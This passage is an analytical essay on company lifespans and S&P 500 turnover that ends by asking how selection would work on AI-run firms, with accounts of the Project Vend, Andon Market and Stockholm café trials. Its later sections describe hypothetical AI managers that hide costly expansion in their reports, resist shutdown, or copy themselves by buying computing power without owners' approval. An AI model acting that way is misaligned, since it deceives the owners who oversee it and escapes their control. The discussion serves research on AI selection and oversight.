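If the committee replaces 20 of the 500 members every year, the average stay will be 25 years. A single year with 30 replacements would give 17 years, so the published series uses a seven-year moving average to smooth out unusual years. The table combines figures from Apollo's *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining* (2026), an Innosight report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2020) and Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index*. The last column works backwards from the average stay to the replacement rate.

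| Year | Reported tenure | Replacements a year this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 61 years | 8 |
| 1965 | 33 years | 15 |
| 1980 | 25 years | 20 |
| 1990 | 20 years | 25 |
| 2012 | 18 years | 28 |
| 2016 | 24 years | 21 |
| 2020 | 21 years | 24 |

Nearly all of the decline came before 1990. Since then tenure has fallen, risen and fallen again, and in 2020 it was slightly longer than in 1990.

Apollo, an investment firm, puts the average tenure of S&P 500 companies at 15 years for 2026, which looks like an old forecast. The only outside sources listed for its chart are Innosight reports, the newest from 2021. That report, which Huron (2026) reposted, predicted a tenure of 15 to 20 years during this decade. It also counted 20 replacements in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020, a rate that implies a tenure of about 26 years. Refinitiv (2025) reports an average of 25 new members a year, which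 implies a tenure of 20 years.

Innosight's earlier forecasts predicted faster turnover. One summary predicted a tenure of 14 years by 2026, and the 2018 report predicted 12 by 2027. According to Value Investing World (2014), the firm warned in 2012 that 75% of the index would be gone by 2027 at the current rate. That percentage doesn't follow from Innosight's own figures. With a tenure of 18 years and every member equally likely to leave, just under 60% of the 2012 members would be gone after 15 years, because some of the companies leaving would have joined after 2012.

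Foster and Kaplan made a better forecast when they predicted that no more than a third of major corporations would remain economically important after 25 years. An average tenure of 20 to 25 years would leave 29% to 37% of companies in the index after 25 years, while their own figure of ten years would leave only 8%.

### Leaving the index is rarely failure

About two thirds of departures from the S&P 500 result from mergers and acquisitions, according to Indexology Blog (2013), which the index's publisher runs. In most of these deals the buyer is also in the index, so the acquired business stays in it as part of the buyer. Only a handful of companies leave because they have shrunk or gone bankrupt.

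Suppose ten companies leave in six months, for the following reasons.

| Reason for leaving | Companies | Still a separate business? |
|---|---|---|
| Another member bought it | 4 | No |
| A private equity firm bought it | 2 | Yes |
| Its market value fell behind | 3 | Yes |
| It went bankrupt and closed | 1 | No |

At this pace, 20 companies leave the index each year, or 4% of its members, which implies an average tenure of 25 years. Only half of the departing companies cease to exist as separate firms, so the annual hazard rate for firm exit is 2%. If one departure in ten is a bankruptcy, the annual hazard of failure is 0.4%, and the average company would last 250 years before failing. That share is probably too high, so the true hazard of failure may be lower.

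A company can also lose its place in the index while it grows. If its market value rises from $12 billion to $14 billion while the value needed to stay in the index rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, the committee may drop it. Macy's left the index during the pandemic and continued to operate department stores. This kind of departure may have become more common. LeCompte's *S&P 500 Deletions Beat the Market?* examined 61 companies that the committee removed for low market value between April 2020 and November 2025. That is about 11 a year, or roughly half of all departures.

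Shares in these 61 companies tended to do worse than the index for the first three months after removal and better over the following six months to a year. Many of these companies were evidently out of favor with investors rather than failing. *You can beat the S&P 500 with stocks that indexes dumped* (Ma, 2024) describes similar research by the investment firm Research Affiliates.

In an analysis quoted by The Acquirer's Multiple (2020), Michael Mauboussin and colleagues classify about a third of removals as failures, by which they mean companies with poor returns, including many that could still pay their debts. They also warn that changes in the committee's criteria distort the turnover figures.

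### A hazard rate that hardly changes with age

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known study of how long public companies last. It uses database records of 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. A company counts as born when it first reports sales in the database and as dead when it stops reporting them, for whatever reason.

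Daepp and colleagues found that a company's hazard rate was about the same however long it had been listed. With a constant yearly rate λ, the share of companies still alive after t years is exp(−λt), and the half-life, the time by which half have gone, is

ln(2)/λ.

The estimate of λ was 0.058, which gives a half-life of 12 years. Methods that do not assume a constant rate gave 10.5 to 10.8 years. Excluding companies still alive at the end reduced the estimated half-life to seven years, because it removed the longest lives from the sample.

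Mergers and acquisitions were the most common cause of death, at 45% of cases. Bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%, although another 28% were listed as "other". *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023) found more evidence of distress in American delistings since 1976. Mergers caused 58% of these, but 39% were "for cause", meaning that the company went bankrupt or broke an exchange's rules, for example because its shares had fallen below $1. Most public companies are far smaller than those in the S&P 500, and smaller companies fail more often.

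One reason the hazard rate is constant among public companies but falls among new firms is that public companies are tracked only from their listing. The median American company that went public between 1976 and 2000 was 7.9 years old at the time, and the median for 2001 to 2022 was 9.5 years. By then most of the fragile firms founded in the same year had closed, so the steepest fall in the hazard rate was already over.

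Selling shares also gives a company a reserve of cash. Daepp and colleagues found fewer company deaths in the first few years after listing than a constant death rate would produce, much like the honeymoon period among new firms in Munich.

Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from other company deaths and found that the rate of each stayed roughly constant as companies aged. The constant overall death rate therefore doesn't seem to result from older companies failing less often but being bought more often.

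The hazard rate may still fall somewhat over several decades. The curve that best fits the full data includes a small share of companies that never die. It implies a hazard rate of 6.8% at first, 5.5% after 20 years and 4.2% after 30. The later values are uncertain because they depend heavily on that small share.

Public companies that were larger when they first appeared in the database tended to last longer, so the hazard rate can depend on size even if it does not depend on age.

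### More turnover and more concentration

Whether public companies now die sooner than before depends on the period. *Die Another Day*, a report from the consultancy BCG (Reeves and Pueschel, 2015), estimated that a public American company had a one in three chance of disappearing within five years, up from one in twenty 50 years earlier. The older figure is suspiciously low. Daepp and colleagues noticed that their own database recorded almost no deaths before 1975, because it left out many companies that had died by then. If BCG's records had the same gap, part of the increase is survivor bias.

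Mauboussin and Callahan found that the share of companies surviving five or seven years after listing fell from the 1970s to the 1990s, then recovered. The average listed company was 12 years old in 1996 and nearly 20 in 2022. They attribute the change mainly to the kinds of companies that list, since far fewer small ones now do.

The growth of listed companies became more erratic in the late twentieth century. In *The Rise in Firm-Level Volatility*, Comin and Philippon (2005) found that risk at individual firms had risen a great deal even as the economy as a whole became steadier. Firm-level risk rose after deregulation and was linked to research spending and access to outside finance. Thesmar and Thoenig (2013) report that the volatility of sales and employment growth doubled between 1955 and 2000, and that industry leaders had become three times as likely to lose their position as in the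 1950s.

In *Contrasting Trends in Firm Volatility*, Thesmar and Thoenig found that volatility had instead fallen among private companies. Only about 1% of American firms with 20 or more employees are public, so rising turnover on the stock market is weak evidence about the typical business. By at least one measure, the broader economy has become less dynamic. According to research by Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania that Gioino describes, new firms' share of all firms has nearly halved since the 1970s because population growth has slowed.

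Meanwhile, the largest American businesses as a group have persistently increased their share of production for a century, according to *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024). The increase came mainly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale since. The largest 0.1% of companies held 47% of corporate assets in the 1930s and now hold 88%, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the research.

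Concentration and turnover can rise together because concentration measures how much of the market the leaders control, whoever they are. A merger can increase both. If four companies each have 20% of a market and one buys another, the buyer's share doubles to 40% and a leading company disappears.

The oldest members of the S&P 500 have lasted better than the warnings suggest. Of the 500 companies in the index in 1957, 86 were still there in 2007 and about 60 in 2019. They left at an average rate of 3.5% a year over the first 50 years and 3.0% a year over the next 12. Over those 12 years the index replaced 4% to 5.5% of its members a year, so companies that had been there for 50 years were less likely to leave than the rest. Many newer members are probably closer to the minimum size and so easier to displace.

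### Why leaders lose their place

A company has to grow a lot just to keep its rank. The median market value of S&P 500 companies, adjusted for inflation, rose from $9 billion in 1996 to $30 billion in 2022. A company at the median in 1996 would have had to grow about 4.7% a year to stay there. A company that did not grow would have fallen in rank, but it could have remained solvent and profitable.

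Changes in technology help explain which companies fall behind. Industrial companies fell from a third of the index in 1969 to 68 members half a century later, while information technology companies rose from 16 to 68. Technology can also entrench leading companies. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and that it rose at about the same time as the investment.

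Sterling Drug shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of new technology from those of a failure to grow. The company had a successful non-aspirin painkiller in Europe, but Foster and Kaplan say it did not launch the drug in the United States for fear of losing sales of its Bayer aspirin. Johnson & Johnson introduced Tylenol instead. Sterling pursued growth with its older product by trying to expand Bayer abroad, but this failed, and Eastman Kodak eventually acquired the company.

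There is less evidence that leading companies usually lose their position because they grow into poor businesses. The worst acquisitions of 1998 to 2001 cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company can lose much of its value and still survive. BCG found that the fastest-shrinking public companies were the most likely to disappear, closely followed by the fastest-growing ones. This resembles the U-shaped pattern among Dutch firms, except that many of the fast growers may have been acquired at a good price. The median buyer of an American public company has paid 29% more than its earlier share price.

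Mergers are the most common immediate reason for leaving the index, and Mauboussin and colleagues found that turnover follows merger activity more closely than innovation. Turnover and mergers both come in waves, which depend partly on share prices and how easily buyers can raise money. Technological change and slow growth probably explain most of the other departures, though none of these studies sorts departures by underlying cause.

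This gives growth-seeking firms one advantage. In the example of ten departures, other members buy four of the companies. If each has 20,000 employees, 80,000 people now work for companies that chose to expand by acquisition, even if the buyers overpaid.

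## What carries over to organizations run by AI

The evidence so far comes from firms run by people. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most operating and strategic decisions, so some causes of the patterns seen in those firms may be weaker or absent.

### From AI agents to firms

Hendrycks expects companies to hand decisions to AI gradually. A company would first use AI for narrow tasks and check the results. After months or years without errors, it would drop the checks to save money. Later it would give the AI open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refused would lose out to their rivals.

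Competition also affects which AI systems spread. Hendrycks argues that an AI told not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform one told never to break it, because the first has more options. Systems that acquire resources, or that are hard to switch off, should also last longer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. AI managers that expand a firm at its owners' expense would have such a trait.

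Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the idea to firms that use AI agents. Selection can act between firms and also among the agents inside each firm, so he divides the Price equation into two parts:

W × change in average trait = Cov(w, z) between firms + average Cov(w, z) within firms.

Here z is the trait, w is the factor by which a firm or a type of agent multiplies, and W is the average of w. Suppose two firms each run 100 AI agents. In the first firm 60 of the agents always push for expansion, and in the second 20 do. Both firms give more work to the agents that bring in the most revenue, and after a year the shares of agents that push for expansion have risen to 70% and 26%. But the first firm has lost money and can afford only 50 agents, while the second now runs 150. Now 74 of the 200 agents (35 + 39) push for expansion, so their overall share has fallen from 40%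 to 37%. Selection within firms raised that share by 7 percentage points, and selection between firms lowered it by 10.

### Whether owners can breed obedient AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection need not produce selfishness when people do the selecting. Farmers who keep the calmest animals end up with a tame herd. Developers and customers can likewise keep the AI systems that follow instructions and drop the others, even in a very competitive market.

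Boudry and Friederich also doubt that natural selection describes how AI changes well. Engineers make large changes on purpose and can partly predict the effects. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, so useful features spread beyond the descendants of the system that first had them. Boudry and Friederich regard things that grow without reproducing, such as empires, as only marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, and most firms also grow without reproducing.

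This reply is weak because buyers can select only for what they observe. Hendrycks points out that an AI can win adoption by merely appearing useful. Suppose 1,000 AI managers run similar firms: 900 follow instructions, 80 openly expand too much, and 20 expand too much but hide the cost in their reports. If owners replace 90% of the open expanders with copies of the other managers, growth-seekers fall from 10% of all managers to about 3%, but most of those left are hiding the cost. If the managers who hide the cost also look slightly better than the rest, so that owners copy them 5% more often each round, they will make up half of all managers after about 80 rounds. That would take about 80 years at one round a year, or 18 months at one round a week.

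Selection can also change a trait that nobody was monitoring. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, charging AI agents for the length of their output made them less accurate.

Growth-seeking should be easier to select against than most hidden faults, because it lowers the firm's profit, which the owners can see. It would be hardest to notice in firms with plenty of spare cash, like the oil companies that Jensen described. Some owners will also want growth for its own sake and tell the AI to pursue it, in which case the firm will grow past its most profitable size even though the AI is doing what it was told.

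Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They agree that if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could make them selfish and very dangerous.

### Which causes of growth and failure would change

The table lists the main causes of the patterns among ordinary firms. The last column is a judgment, since nobody has measured these effects in AI-run organizations.

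| Cause | Effect on ordinary firms | Depends on human staff? | Likely change under AI operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce managers | Limits how fast a firm can grow | Yes | Much weaker |
| Hiring and training | Slows growth and endangers new firms | Yes | Weaker, except for physical work |
| Working capital | Limits growth and endangers fast growers | No | Little change, unless AI cuts costs |
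| Learning one's own efficiency | Makes young firms grow and close more | No | Weaker if copies share their results |
| Reserves against shocks | Protect firms that have them | No | Stronger, if copies share the same faults |
| Credibility with customers | Protects established firms | Partly | Little change |
| Political protection | Protects some large or connected firms | Partly | Weaker, except for large banks |

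**Managers and staff.** In the earlier example, Penrose's limit on growth was 20% a year because each newcomer took up half a manager-year. If setting up a copy of an AI manager took 0.01 manager-years, or two to three working days, the limit would be 50 times as high, at 1,000% a year. New firms would also avoid some of the disadvantages Stinchcombe described, because a copied manager already knows its role. But a shop would still have to find and train people to stock the shelves.

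**Working capital.** The workshop that waited three months for payment could grow by at most 52% a year without borrowing, whoever managed it. If AI lowered the workshop's costs from 90% to 80% of sales, the limit would rise to 144%, but competitors with the same software might soon force prices down and undo the gain. The firm would also have to pay for each AI copy's computing power before its customers paid.

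In the numerical example of Jovanovic's model, owners needed sixteen years of results to judge their firm's efficiency well. Sixteen copies of the same AI manager in different towns could collect that many results in one year. Pooling the results would help them judge only what the copies have in common, such as how well the AI buys stock, and not local conditions, such as whether a café is on a good street.

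**Reserves.** In the earlier example, a firm with three independent shops had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them all in a year. If half of each shop's 10% risk came from a fault in the AI that ran all three, the chance would be about 5%. A chain run by copies of one AI therefore needs more capital than a chain with the same number of independent shops. But it can probably cut its spending on computing in a bad month more easily than an ordinary firm can lay off staff.

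The new plants in Foster and colleagues' study lacked customer demand, and copying an AI manager does not create it. An AI manager with a good record elsewhere might win customers' trust sooner, as a well-known franchise does, though some customers may prefer to deal with people.

**Politics and law.** A company with few employees can't warn a government that thousands of jobs are at risk, and it can't offer local politicians as many jobs for their area. A large AI-run bank could still expect a rescue, because its collapse would hurt its lenders as much as the collapse of a bank run by people. The law requires a person or company to be responsible for what the AI does. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that the human staff of a San Francisco shop with an AI manager are legally employees of Andon Labs, the company behind the shop.

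Without a shortage of managers, a firm that pursued growth harder could outgrow its rivals much faster, which makes step 2 of the prediction more plausible, but it could also run out of cash much sooner. Penrose's limit has probably kept some ambitious firms from expanding beyond their means.

### Copying instead of growing

An AI management setup, meaning the model and its instructions, tools and procedures, can spread without any firm getting bigger. Suppose one setup runs a chain of ten cafés under a single owner, and another runs fifty cafés that each have a different owner. A researcher who compared firm sizes would judge the first setup more successful, although the second runs five times as many cafés.

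Franchises already spread by copying a business setup, but someone has to train a manager for each new outlet. Copying an AI setup could be much quicker. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for people who want their companies run by Pion, the software it uses to run its own businesses.

A setup can spread even if the firms that use it often fail. Suppose 20% of the cafés that use a setup close every year, and new owners open 30 copies for every 100 cafés that survive. The number of cafés then grows by 4% a year (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), although no firm grows and every firm has a 20% chance of closing each year. Steps 2 and 3 of the prediction could therefore both be false of firms even as a setup gradually takes over the market.

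But copying also gives owners more control over what spreads. They will mostly copy setups that made money or caused little trouble, and a setup that expands at its owner's expense does neither. An AI that never proposes opening a second café could end up running thousands of them because owners keep copying it. And if every café adopts the same setup, selection will have no differences to act on.

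### Shops and a café with AI managers

The best-documented trial is Project Vend, a small shop in the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic. It began in 2025 with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's model Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

Anthropic reports that the shop lost money in its first phase. The AI sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Employees could easily talk it into discounts, and it began offering discount codes again within days of announcing that it would stop.

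By December 2025, newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks at the AI-run shop, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was making the AI follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A new copy of the shop could have these routines on its first day, whereas ordinary firms take years to develop them. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and sorted out problems with customers, so a business that had to pay for all this help might still have lost money.

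Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, to put more pressure on the shopkeeper to perform. The chief executive set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and told the shopkeeper to "build the empire". Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Neither noticed that a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price would break American law until an employee told them.

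The talk of empire is weak evidence of growth-seeking, because the AI was playing a role that Anthropic had given it. The shop expanded to New York and London, but only because employees there wanted shops too. It could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular products.

Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training Claude to be helpful, which made it treat customers like friends. An AI that is too obliging fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with tame animals better than Hendrycks's prediction. But making the AI less obliging is an obvious way to make such a shop more profitable, and Hendrycks worries about this kind of commercial pressure.

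Andon Labs' later businesses have had more trouble finding customers. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique on a three-year lease, and gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000. After 13 days, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing but that novelty would bring people in only once. By September, $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. If the store kept losing $8,000 a month, the money would run out around May 2027, with almost two years left on the lease.

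People did much of the work at Andon Market. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. In August, Luna, the store's AI manager, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it wrote (Stan 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

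Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the company's account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). In November the café was still unprofitable, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

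| Business | Period | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | 2025 | Lost money | Restocked the shop and supplied the goods |
| Project Vend, second phase | To December 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Delivered goods, stocked shelves and fixed problems |
| Andon Market | April to September 2026 | $100,000 fell to $60,000 | Staffed the store |
| Stockholm café | Spring to November 2026 | Unprofitable | Prepared and served the food |

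These results may soon be out of date. The first shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that Andon Market was using Claude Fable 5.2 by December 2026.

None of these trials can show selection, because profit does not decide whether the businesses survive. Andon Labs' founders say in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they opened the store because they believe AI-run stores are coming anyway, and that they are not trying to build a worldwide chain of them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to market the company. Either way, the store can lose money and stay open as long as it produces research or publicity.

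The businesses are also too few and too similar to generalize from. Andon Labs helped set up all of them, and Claude has run both Project Vend and Andon Market. About 20% of new American establishments close in their first year. At that rate, three new businesses would have a 51% chance of all surviving the year.

### Observations that would test the prediction

Researchers can't give the same human founder two levels of ambition, but they can give copies of the same AI manager different instructions. Half could aim for the highest profit, and half could expand whenever they had the cash. If all of them started with the same money and nobody rescued them, any consistent difference in growth or exit would come from the instructions. This would avoid the main problem in studies of ordinary firms, where efficiency may cause both growth and survival.

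If growth-seeking raised the yearly hazard rate from 10% to 15%, the experiment would need almost 700 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Running that many real shops would be very expensive, but simulated ones are cheap. Andon Labs already runs models through a simulated vending business hundreds of times, sometimes in direct competition, according to *What happens when AI runs a store*, from the newsletter Sources. However, a simulation's programmers decide how customers, lenders and courts behave, and those choices could determine whether growth helps or hurts a business.

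Such an experiment would test steps 2 and 3 of the prediction. Step 1 requires lasting differences in how hard organizations pursue growth, but AI-run businesses may switch AI models every few months. Project Vend used three versions of Claude in less than a year. Researchers could check whether a business that expanded unusually fast under one model kept doing so under the next. If it did, the cause would probably be its instructions, its procedures or its owner.

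To test step 4, researchers would have to track setups as well as firms, recording which setups owners copy, why they choose them, and how much revenue and computing power each setup controls. The prediction would gain support if growth-seeking setups increased their share even where owners were trying to get rid of them, and lose support if owners reliably replaced them or if they spread only among owners who had asked for growth. The most worrying observation would be AI-run businesses using their own earnings to buy computing power and start copies of themselves without any owner's approval, because owners could then no longer choose which setups spread.
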